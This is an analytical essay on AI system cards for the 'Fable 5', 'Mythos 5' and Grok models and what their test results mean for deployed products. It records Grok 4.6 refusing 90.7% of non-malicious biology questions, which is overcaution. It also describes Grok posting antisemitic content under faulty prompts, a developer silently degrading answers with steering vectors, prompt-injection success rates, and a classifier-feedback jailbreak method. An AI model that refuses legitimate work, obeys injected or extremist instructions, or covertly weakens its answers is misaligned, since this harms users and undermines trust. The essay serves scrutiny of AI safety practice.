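The two models were about equally vulnerable without safeguards, but the older safeguards worked much better with Opus 4.8. Anthropic was still planning to deploy the updated safeguards when it published the card, so the 0% result was for a product that customers didn't yet have.

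Anthropic calls Fable 5 its most robust generally available model against prompt injection, since it has the same weights as Mythos 5. But a programmer whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 is relying on a more vulnerable model. In coding tests with safeguards on, attack success rates were low for both models, at 0.41% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning.

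The alignment tests look for behaviour such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse. In the main audit of Mythos 5, other AI models tried to draw out bad behaviour in about 2,900 investigations. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its classifiers and fallback in about 440 shorter investigations, all about misuse. More than half of the Fable 5 conversations fell back to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's good result partly reflects that model's behaviour. The result may also go out of date even if Fable 5's weights don't change, because fallback always uses the most recent Opus model.

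The label "Mythos 5" is ambiguous. In the card, it usually means the model without safeguards, but the launch post describes the Glasswing partners' version as having only the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The card's biology results for Mythos 5 may therefore include answers that the partners' version would block.

### A regression corrected in the system prompt

The difference between the model and the product also matters for users in distress. In the card's summary, Anthropic reports some regressions in how the model handles discussions of suicide and self-harm, and says that updates to claude.ai's system prompt "largely dealt with" them.

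In one test, Anthropic's experts describe a person, their aims and their tactics, and a Claude model plays that person in a conversation of several turns with the model being tested. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model responded appropriately throughout.

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% | 96% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 54% | Not available there |
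| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | Not available there |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% |

Fable 5 has the lowest score of the three public models on the API (58%, ±14 points) and the highest on claude.ai (96%, ±6 points). With margins this wide, the drop from Mythos Preview's 70% to 58% could be partly chance, but the gap between Fable 5's two scores is too large to be explained that way. Single-message tests would not have revealed the problem, since Fable 5 gave harmless answers to 99.34% of risky messages on the API and 99.95% on claude.ai.

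Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5 more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, which is clinically contested advice, and more often introduced a diagnosis the user hadn't mentioned. The new system prompt made both less frequent. It was only partly effective against responses that supported a user's wish to avoid professional help, and even less effective against those that described self-harm as a useful way of coping. "Largely dealt with" therefore slightly overstates the improvement, even for claude.ai.

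The improvement doesn't automatically extend to other products. If a company builds a companion app on the API without adding safety instructions, the 58% is a better guide to its product than the 96%. Anthropic encourages developers to apply comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress. Developers could copy the relevant instructions from claude.ai's system prompt, which Anthropic refers to as public. They would still have to test the result, because an app's own instructions to play a character or always agree with the user might weaken the safety instructions.

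The claude.ai prompt directs users with eating disorders to a working helpline, while the model on the API may still recommend one that has closed. A developer who tried Fable 5 on claude.ai wouldn't see this mistake, and someone using the developer's app might call the closed helpline.

Fable 5's child safety scores also don't show how well the safeguards in products for children work. In long conversations that test child safety, the model behaved appropriately 88% of the time on the API without a system prompt and 96% on claude.ai, which Anthropic restricts to adults. Anthropic's rules require companies that serve minors to add their own safeguards.

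The claude.ai prompt probably also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests. In a broader test covering 16 policy areas, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on the API and 0.49% on claude.ai. It gave harmless responses to 96.94% of harmful requests on the API and 98.51% on claude.ai. Mythos 5, without Fable 5's extra classifiers, did so for 97.09% of harmful requests, so those classifiers made no measurable difference to that result. Anthropic describes the Fable 5 figures as a snapshot from early June 2026, because it updates prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from the models.

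### Stolen weights and the Risk Reports

System prompts and classifiers also offer no protection if someone steals the weights. Anthropic warns in the card that a highly sophisticated state with ample resources could have "a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Offering Mythos 5 only to vetted partners doesn't remove this danger, because Fable 5 uses the same weights.

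Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and concludes that it hasn't reached CB-2, though it says this judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models.

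The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless crop-protection exercise. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with plant disease specialists. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But experts found that Mythos 5 rarely produced original ideas and often continued with plans after identifying flaws in them.

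Anthropic nevertheless expects that the model could speed up expert teams trying to develop new biological weapons. A state that can assemble such a team may also be able to steal the weights. It could then run the model without the developer's classifiers, as someone who downloads gpt-oss can. The classifiers are therefore least useful against the attacker who may matter most, and the tests on the helpful-only version are more relevant to this threat than the tests of Fable 5's classifiers.

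Anthropic had no evidence that states were prioritising attempts to steal the model, and it didn't consider theft more likely than for other generally available models. It assessed the overall risk of new chemical or biological weapons from Mythos 5 as low, but higher than for any of its previous models and with significant uncertainty. It promised a fuller discussion in a forthcoming Risk Report.

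Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, a system card accompanies each major release and explains how the new model changes the latest risk assessment. A Risk Report covers all of the company's models and explains how their capabilities, the possible threats and the safeguards relate to one another. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports regularly, but not with every model. If a new model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, the policy requires the company to publish an analysis of the new model's risks, which can appear in the system card.

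This division keeps Anthropic from repeating its whole safety case in every card, but a model can come out before the report that covers its risks. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, the most recent Risk Report was from February, before the release of any Mythos-class model. The next report was supposed to discuss the remaining risk in detail, but Anthropic didn't publish it until August, in a redacted version.

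A Risk Report can also change the risk assessment in a new system card for reasons unrelated to the model that card covers. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The card refers to the August Risk Report, which explains that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain.

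### What changed with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also share the same weights and system card. Vetted life scientists can apply to use Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards, and Anthropic planned similar access for cybersecurity specialists. Mythos 5.1 also runs inside Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs. All Claude Enterprise customers can use Claude Security without direct access to the model.

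Anthropic also changed the filters on the public version, Fable 5.1, to let it look for vulnerabilities in source code. The filters still block other risky cyber work. Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more readily than Claude Opus 5's. Its summary includes no rates for this comparison, so a security team can't tell from it how often a legitimate request will be blocked.

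In the new card, Anthropic again promises to state which version it tested in each section, but some of its descriptions conflict. It describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards in one place and no safeguards in another. Near the start of the risk chapter, it says that all evaluations in the section used the final Mythos 5.1, but it later says that several of the biology tests used an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic thinks that version may have been worse than the final model at judging how realistic its own plans were, so it is slightly less confident in the results.

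Anthropic still relies on the system prompt for some of the product's safety. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. On claude.ai, safety instructions in the system prompt improved results for both single requests and longer conversations. The advice for developers who use the API is therefore much the same as in June.

Paddo reports that Anthropic put Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same benchmark table for the first time, which gave readers a more direct measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. According to the same post, every successful attack in one set of Anthropic's tests occurred while the fallback model was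 answering.

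## The Fable 5 safeguard that users were not meant to see

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Page 13 of the system card described another safeguard, for requests about developing frontier language models, that Anthropic would apply without telling the user.

Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted on the forum LessWrong a day after the release, quotes it in full. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". The card's examples of restricted work were pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and longest stage of training), systems that spread training over many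 computers, and AI chip design.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. On a hypothetical service with 10,000 client organisations and 100 million requests a month, it would weaken about 30,000 answers a month. If those all went to 0.1% of the organisations, ten clients would receive an average of 3,000 each. Most customers would never encounter the safeguard, but a start-up that trains its own models might encounter it every day.

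The launch post didn't mention this safeguard. It listed the three areas with visible classifiers and said users would be told whenever a request went to Opus. That was true of those areas, but the post gave readers no reason to suspect there was another.

### How a steering vector works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations and passes them to the next layer. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which software adds to the activations at a chosen layer while the model is running:

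h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original list of activations, v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. One common way to make a steering vector is to run the model on two sets of examples, such as careless code and careful code, and subtract the average activations for the careful code from those for the careless code. Adding the result then pushes the model towards writing careless code. Anthropic didn't explain in the card how it made its vectors, so this example only illustrates the technique.

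Unlike a filter, a steering vector changes the computation that produces the text, so the user gets an ordinary-looking answer and no error message. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, unlike training, and its effect ends when the software stops adding the vector. It is closest to a product-level mitigation because the developer applies it during use, but it works inside the network.

The other two methods are also hard to classify. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. ChatGPT did this when it rewrote requests for DALL·E 3, but Anthropic's purpose was to get a less useful answer. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest unchanged. A developer can store those weights separately and load them only for flagged requests, so the training affects only some conversations. The words "such as" and "or" left it unclear which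 methods Anthropic used.

Anthropic still needed some way to detect the relevant requests, as it does for its visible safeguards, but its response after detecting them was unusual. The day after the release, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) that he believed Anthropic had never before announced silent interventions of this kind.

### Anthropic's reasons for hiding it

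In the card, Anthropic said it was worried about helping other developers build powerful AI systems faster, and without safeguards comparable to its own. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical safeguard would also restrain companies willing to break those terms. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* reports that Anthropic also wanted to keep foreign adversaries from overtaking the United States in advanced chips and language models.

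These reasons for restricting the model don't explain why Anthropic hid the safeguard. It explained the secrecy only when it apologised, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, and so release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

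The argument has some merit. If users can see when a filter triggers, they can keep rewording a request until it gets through, so the developer also has to block a wide margin of similar requests. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* cites a UK AI Security Institute method that finds jailbreaks this way, repeatedly changing a prompt based on whether a classifier flags it. A slightly worse answer gives an attacker much less information about whether the filter triggered.

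The essay also asks why Anthropic didn't use silent safeguards against more dangerous requests if they work so well. Fable 5 could pretend to search a program for security flaws and then report that it had found none. But a legitimate security team that got this answer by mistake might conclude that its software was safe. A false positive in AI research could do similar damage to someone's work, and users had no way to check Anthropic's promise that there would be very few.

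### The backlash and the reversal

Some critics objected to the restriction itself, whether or not users could see it. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would increase its power over others by continuing to use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging their attempts to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that the policy would slow AI-related research on diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes both critics.

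Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He considered Anthropic's visible filters frustrating but consistent, and asked why it hadn't used a visible filter for AI research too. Customers could also have paid twice the price of the current Opus models for an answer that Anthropic had deliberately made worse.

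Anthropic agreed to change the safeguard late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The company said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week. Lambert, who had asked for almost exactly this, praised the quick change but said it didn't fully restore his trust.

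The reversal did not address objections to the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the new visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, by contrast thought that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models, even if some of them were competitive, and that its serious mistake was to hide what it was doing.

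An Anthropic spokesperson warned Goldman that with the visible version, users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. In the comments on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, one user reported that Fable 5 had already switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The work was so good that the user wouldn't have noticed the switch without the message. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that even a careful user could easily have missed the hidden version.

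### What Anthropic rewrote, removed and kept

On 11 June, Anthropic published a revised system card with a changelog that lists its edits about the safeguard.

| Part of the card | Change |
|---|---|
| Section 1.5, on new safeguards | Anthropic rewrote the description, so that flagged requests now fall back to an Opus model |
| Section 2.4.3.1, on the risk that Claude undermines research at other AI developers | Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the original safeguard, and the word "further", because the safeguard no longer differed in nature from the others |
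| Section 7.6, on model welfare | Anthropic kept its concerns about the original safeguard and made clear that they apply to the earlier version |

The changelog is more specific than many, but it leaves out some of the changes to Section 1.5. Anthropic removed the estimates of 0.03% of traffic and 0.1% of organisations without replacing them, although it expected the new version to make more mistakes. It also removed a statement that recent models could accelerate their own development. It kept its concern about helping less careful developers and the point about its terms of service.

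Neither the changelog nor the rewritten section mentions that the original safeguard was invisible to users, though the changelog links to Anthropic's statement on X, where readers can learn this. The system card's cover is still dated 9 June, so a reference to "the system card of 9 June" could mean either text. The original wording is now easiest to find in articles by people who objected to it. Anthropic could have avoided this by printing the old passage in the changelog.

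Section 7.6 gives the most detail on how the original safeguard affected the model. It is part of the card's chapter on model welfare, the question of whether an AI system might have experiences or interests that matter morally. Anthropic describes the safeguard there as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes of the safeguard made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in its reasoning, and the model showed apparent distress. Anthropic then monitored the model's behaviour and used probes on its internal signals, and found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched.

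Anthropic also considered whether the safeguard went against the model's preferences. It gave Claude models internal documents about the plan and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by the launch. Mythos 5 preferred the later approach of falling back to an Opus model, but still had some concerns about it.

The prototypes disrupted the model's reasoning, so it was evidently difficult to limit a model in one subject without causing other problems. This finding is relevant even to readers who doubt that a language model can suffer. Anthropic had said in the original card that it expected "minimal behavioral impact" beyond the intended limits, but it gave no test results to support this.

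### Telling the public and telling the user

Anthropic publicly disclosed the hidden safeguard. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* pointed out that the company could easily have left it out of the card, since the model would still have seemed helpful. Critics could object within hours because Anthropic had described the safeguard, and their objections led the company to change the product within two days.

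But one passage in such a long document is a poor way to inform people, especially when the launch post doesn't mention the restriction. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that the documentation didn't disclose it. Engadget and Mint also described the restriction as secretly sending requests to a weaker model, which the original card had specifically ruled out.

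Even a prominent and accurate description of the safeguard wouldn't have told users whether Anthropic had weakened a particular answer. Public disclosure lets customers decide whether to accept the policy and buy the product, but they need a notice when the safeguard acts to decide whether to rely on an answer, ask another model or complain. Stable Diffusion's filter had the opposite problem, because users could see that it had blacked out an image but its developers had hidden the list of concepts it blocked.

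Users can also help correct a safeguard by reporting its mistakes, which they can't do if the safeguard is hidden. The day after the launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and saw the biology filter pass the question to a weaker model. By the time the writer's article came out, Fable 5 was answering the question normally. In August, Anthropic changed the biology safeguards, which reduced fallbacks in that area by about 85% in its own tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It isn't clear how much complaints contributed to either change.

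Anthropic could have let outside auditors measure the hidden safeguard's error rate without giving attackers any signal to work with. That would have helped the public judge whether false positives were really rare, but a researcher who got a disappointing answer would still not have known whether the safeguard was the cause.

### What a test result would have meant

Suppose a university group gives Fable 5 a benchmark of 100 machine-learning tasks, and the unrestricted model would solve 80% of them. The hidden safeguard acts on 20 tasks and halves the success rate on those to 40%. The group would then expect a score of

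80 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.40 = 72.

The group would publish 72% and might rank Fable 5 below a rival with 75%. Running the benchmark again wouldn't correct the score, because repetition averages out luck, but the safeguard would affect the same tasks each time. If the fallback were visible, the group could identify the 20 affected tasks and report 80% on the others. That figure could still be misleading, since the affected tasks might be harder than the rest.

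The June card gives a real example involving the visible safeguards. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Fable 5 scored 84.3% and fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials, so readers can see that the lower score belongs to a product that sometimes used another model. Anthropic says that Fable 5's benchmark scores reflect its production safeguards, but it doesn't specify whether these included the hidden one, and its changelogs list no new runs after the replacement. Including the hidden safeguard would probably make a negligible difference on most of the benchmarks, which have little to do with building language models.

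The problem would have been worse for researchers who used Fable 5 as an assistant. If a new training method failed in an experiment, the idea might have been bad, or Fable 5 might have written poor code because the safeguard was active. Many AI safety researchers work on training methods, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes friends of its author in the field who couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard and were reluctant to use the model at all.

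Some of these researchers study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. If they had tested Fable 5 and found that it did suspiciously badly at AI research, they could have attributed the result to the model's own goals when Anthropic had caused it. Outside estimates of how well AI can do AI research would also have been too low if they relied on Fable 5, because the safeguard was meant to weaken the model at some of the work they measure.

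## Grok: behaviour changed by system prompts and product code

The effects of changes to xAI's chatbot Grok have often been public within hours, because Grok replies to people openly on the social network X. Between May 2025 and January 2026, three such episodes caused international scandal. xAI blamed the first two on changes outside the model's weights and responded to the third by restricting the product.

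Elon Musk founded xAI. SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired it in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), and xAI now also uses the name SpaceXAI. People can use Grok through its app, website or API, or by mentioning @grok in a post on X.

### May 2025: someone edits the prompt

On 14 May 2025, @grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including a question about the streaming service HBO Max changing its name. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the reply bot's system prompt early on 14 May. Edser's article for PC Gamer quotes xAI's explanation that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

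Only the system prompt had changed, which is why the behaviour could appear and disappear within about a day. Testing before release could not have revealed an edit made long afterwards. A system card could still have stated who could change the prompt and who had to approve changes. That information wouldn't go out of date with every edit, and it was relevant to this failure because the person who changed the prompt had bypassed xAI's review process.

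xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to set up a monitoring team that works around the clock, and to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

### July 2025: a code update adds old instructions

Less than two months later, on 8 July, @grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised on 12 July and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. By its account, an update to the code that feeds the bot had added outdated instructions to the prompt and was active for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. These instructions pushed its replies towards extremism in threads full of extremist posts.

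Edser reports that Musk instead attributed the posts to Grok's eagerness to please and to users who manipulated it with their prompts. A tendency to please users comes at least partly from training, so Musk's explanation concerns the model rather than the code that xAI blamed. Both explanations could be right. The old instructions may have triggered the posts, but a model trained more firmly against hateful content might not have followed them.

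xAI said it had identified the responsible lines through experiments in which it varied the instructions. Such experiments can show that the lines affected this model, but not how much the model itself contributed. For that, xAI would have to give the same instructions and the same posts to other models and compare the replies.

xAI later published some evidence that behaviour also depends on the model. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes an automated audit in which some system prompts encouraged misuse. Grok 4.20 went along with the misuse in 32% of those scenarios, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1 and 16% for Grok 4. xAI calls the increase a side effect of better instruction following. A model that follows system prompts more reliably may also be more likely to follow harmful ones, so developers can't count better instruction following as a pure gain in safety.

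xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Even a good card would probably not have revealed the problem, because tests with the intended prompt would not have included the outdated instructions. xAI needed to test the assembled product after the update and before the public used it.

xAI's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (2025) lists monitoring the public use of Grok on X and responding quickly as a way to reduce risk. This helped the company find the bad instructions in July, but the posts were already public by the time anyone could respond. The same would be true of an image that humiliates someone.

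### January 2026: edited photographs of real people

Around the New Year, users on X asked @grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. The account posted the results in public replies. On 9 January, X limited image generation and editing by @grok to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from using @grok to edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Journalists then found that the separate Grok app could still produce them.

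These restrictions were all product-level: a limit on who could use the feature, a filter on what it could do, and a rule based on the user's location. The result also depended heavily on whether someone used X or the app. The product let people edit photographs that someone else had posted, and its safeguards allowed the results; nobody had tampered with a prompt this time. xAI could presumably have turned the feature off as quickly as it removed the bad instructions in July, so the slower response probably came from deciding what to prohibit rather than from technical difficulty.

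Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, followed by California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that rates media for families, announced its own review of the chatbot on 27 January and noted that xAI was under investigation over explicit images of women and children.

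Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reviews Grok as a product. Its testers used the mobile app, the website and the @grok account, and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". They found that Grok was poor at identifying users under 18 and often produced sexual and violent material. Apple's store rated the app suitable for ages 13 and up. A parent could learn more from this review than from a test of the model through the API, because it covers age checks and the places where teenagers encounter Grok.

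xAI's cards would not have warned anyone about the image edits. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November, has no tests of image generation. In the Grok 4.20 card, which came out three months after the scandal, xAI lists text as the model's only output and mentions the image generator, Grok Imagine, as a tool that the model can use on grok.com and X. The card has no safety results for the generator, and an audit of published cards found none for Grok Imagine itself.

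SpaceX warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer safety filters, could lead to regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation, according to *Wired* reporting reproduced in *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. The company had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about sexualised images.

### The system prompt as a safeguard

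The system prompt that caused trouble in May 2025 was also one of Grok's main protections. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, describes a refusal policy that xAI placed in the prompt. Under this policy, the model should decline requests that show a clear intent to cause serious harm, and xAI adds a warning about jailbreaks. xAI also relies on prompt instructions as its primary safeguard against deception and political bias.

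xAI reports that these instructions greatly reduced harmful answers, but the card contains only the results with the instructions in place. Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests, at most 1% even with jailbreaks. Readers can't tell how many it would have answered without the prompt, which is what they would need to know to judge the danger of a faulty edit. The card also doesn't mention the antisemitic posts of the previous month.

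A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported a test of how a change to the prompt affected the model's honesty. The test puts the model under pressure to lie and compares its answer with the one it gives without that pressure. When Grok 4 Fast reasoned before answering, it contradicted itself in 47% of cases. After xAI added an instruction to answer factual questions truthfully and not mislead the user, the rate fell to 21%. Without reasoning, the same instruction lowered the rate only from 63% to 54%.

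The card is unclear about which of these figures applies to customers. xAI first writes that it uses honesty instructions in Grok 4 Fast. It then says the deployed prompt doesn't include them, and recommends that developers add their own. A business that read only the first passage might think it already had the protection.

When businesses use Grok 4 Fast through the API, xAI puts a fixed safety prompt before every conversation. The business's own system message comes after it, and xAI trained the model to follow that message only where it doesn't violate the safety policy. A company can therefore forbid Grok from producing adult content, for example, but can't delete xAI's rules against helping with weapons. This gives xAI more control than an ordinary system prompt would, though the protection still depends on the model following the text.

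### What the Grok 4.20 figures cover

Grok also has input filters. In the Grok 4 model card, xAI says these filters target biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material, but it gives no error rates.

xAI did publish error rates for the biology and chemistry filter in the Grok 4.1 card, and then left them out of the Grok 4.20 card. The ranges below cover the two configurations of each model. Lower is better in every row.

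| Result | What it concerns | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests answered | Model | 5–7% | 0% |
| Answered after a jailbreak in the user's message | Model | 0–2% | 1–2% |
| Answered after a jailbreak in the system message | Model | 0–2% | 0% |
| Malicious tasks carried out as an agent | Probably the model | 4–14% | 30% |
| Prompt injection attacks that succeeded | Probably the model | 1–5% | 33% |
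| Restricted biology requests missed | Filter | 3% | Not reported |
| Biology requests missed, with prompt injection | Filter | 20% | Not reported |
| Restricted chemistry requests missed | Filter | 0% | Not reported |
| Chemistry requests missed, with prompt injection | Filter | 12% | Not reported |

None of the Grok 4.20 figures measures the filter or the complete product. xAI specifies that the chat results are for "the underlying model". It isn't explicit about whether the same is true of the agent tests, but a filter for biology and chemistry would rarely stop fraud or the theft of someone's emails.

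Tests of what xAI calls "the underlying model" may still include a system prompt. xAI used that phrase for Grok 4.1, which it tested with its production prompt, and it doesn't specify which prompt it used for Grok 4.20. A company that runs the model with a different prompt can't be sure of getting the same results.

Grok 4.20 refused more often in ordinary chat than Grok 4.1 but did worse in agent tests. The agent results are more worrying for a business that lets Grok read incoming email, because a third of the prompt injection attacks succeeded in the Grok 4.20 test, compared with at most 5% for Grok 4.1. xAI doesn't comment on the increase. It nevertheless concludes, in almost the same words it used for Grok 4.1, that its safety training greatly improves robustness.

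It also repeats a sentence from the Grok 4.1 card claiming that the filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted knowledge. In November, the card supported that claim with error rates of 3% and 0%, but it also reported that the filter missed one in five biology requests when the attacker added a prompt injection. The April document omits these figures.

The Grok 4.1 results have gaps too. The jailbreak test counts only requests that the model would have refused without the jailbreak, which is why jailbreaks can appear to make Grok 4.1 safer in the table. xAI reports how often the filter missed harmful requests, but not how often it blocked harmless ones. A filter that rejected every question containing the word "virus" might do well on this test, even though it would block ordinary biology questions.

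As in the earlier example of 100 harmful requests, these separate figures don't give a rate for the whole product. To measure that rate, xAI would have to send the same disguised biology requests through both the model and the filter.

xAI also corrected an earlier mistake in the Grok 4.1 card. It had described its refusal test as covering six languages, but discovered that previous cards reported results only for the English prompts. The near-perfect scores for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast therefore don't show how either model responded in Arabic or Chinese.

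### Newer cards, and a product that uses other companies' models

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 9 July 2026, and the news site Forkast (2026) noted in a headline that it had no model card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated five days after the launch. The company published the Grok 4.6 card on 12 August, the day it released the model.

The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 model cards are clearer than the Grok 4.20 card because they separate capability tests, which SpaceXAI mostly ran with safeguards off, from refusal tests with safeguards on. With all safeguards active, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry requests. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 100% for both. These figures are closer to what a customer would get, but they don't show how many of the refusals came from the filter rather than the model.

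The filters may not apply to every customer. SpaceXAI adds them only "on some deployment surfaces" and doesn't say which. Grok 4.6 is available through the company's API, the coding tool Cursor, add-ins for Microsoft Office and several outside services. A business that buys access through one of these can't tell from the card whether its requests pass through the filters.

According to the card, Grok 4.6 refused none of the benign tasks in SpaceXAI's own hacking test and complied with 6.9% of the requests that the company thought it should refuse. Claude Opus 4.8 complied with 22.8% of those requests and GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7%. The comparison favours Grok because some of the requests are dual-use (useful for attack or defence), and other developers may deliberately permit them.

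Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of high-severity biology questions that SpaceXAI describes as non-malicious. The company ran most tests in the biology chapter without its production safeguards, so these refusals probably come from training. SpaceXAI may have good reasons for the refusals, but they limit its promise to preserve scientific research as a legitimate use.

SpaceXAI revised the Grok 4.6 model card after five days and included a list of changes. The company corrected the results of four tests, including those for hacking and self-harm, but the list omits the old numbers, so readers need a copy of the first version to see how much the results changed.

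Neither card covers Grok in SpaceXAI's consumer apps or on X, where the three scandals happened, because the company had not yet added Grok 4.5 or 4.6 to them when it wrote the cards. SpaceXAI has also released a newer model, reported under the headline *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). If Grok 4.7 has a card, it is hard to find.

In both cards, SpaceXAI promises never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". It first published this promise about a month after the dispute over Anthropic's hidden safeguard. In October 2026, however, Musk announced that Grok Bot, an agent product, would send some requests to other companies' models. The Russian-language article *Илон Маск подключил к Grok Bot чужие модели* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 handles some text tasks, Midjourney makes images and Suno makes music.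 The product chooses the model automatically, and users can't select one.

Customers can see afterwards which model handled each request, whereas Anthropic's safeguard was silent. But when a request goes to Claude or Midjourney, a Grok model card can't describe Claude's refusals or Midjourney's image filters. Businesses can give Grok Bot a list of permitted models, which it follows by default, but this isn't guaranteed. A hospital whose contracts restrict who may process patient data would need to know that before using the product, and wouldn't find it in a model card for Grok 4.6.

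### What a published system prompt lets outsiders check

The Grok 4 card links to the GitHub repository where xAI publishes the system prompts for its consumer products. GitHub keeps earlier versions of each file, so outsiders can see what changed and when. In July 2025, journalists found a recently added instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and saw that xAI deleted it after Grok's antisemitic posts. The public could therefore question xAI about a specific instruction days before the company published its own explanation.

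But in that explanation, xAI blamed instructions that a code update had added. A published prompt file can't show what other text the software inserts, such as old instructions or posts from the surrounding thread. It also can't reveal an unauthorised edit like the one in May if whoever makes it leaves the public copy unchanged. Readers have to trust that the published prompt matches the live one. xAI could reduce this problem by having the live system publish its prompt automatically whenever it changes.

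Anthropic has published the system prompts for claude.ai and its mobile apps since August 2024, with dated entries for its models. These prompts don't apply to the API, so a researcher can send the same questions to a Claude model through the API with and without the published prompt and measure the difference. Anthropic did much the same when it used prompt instructions to improve Fable 5's responses about self-harm.

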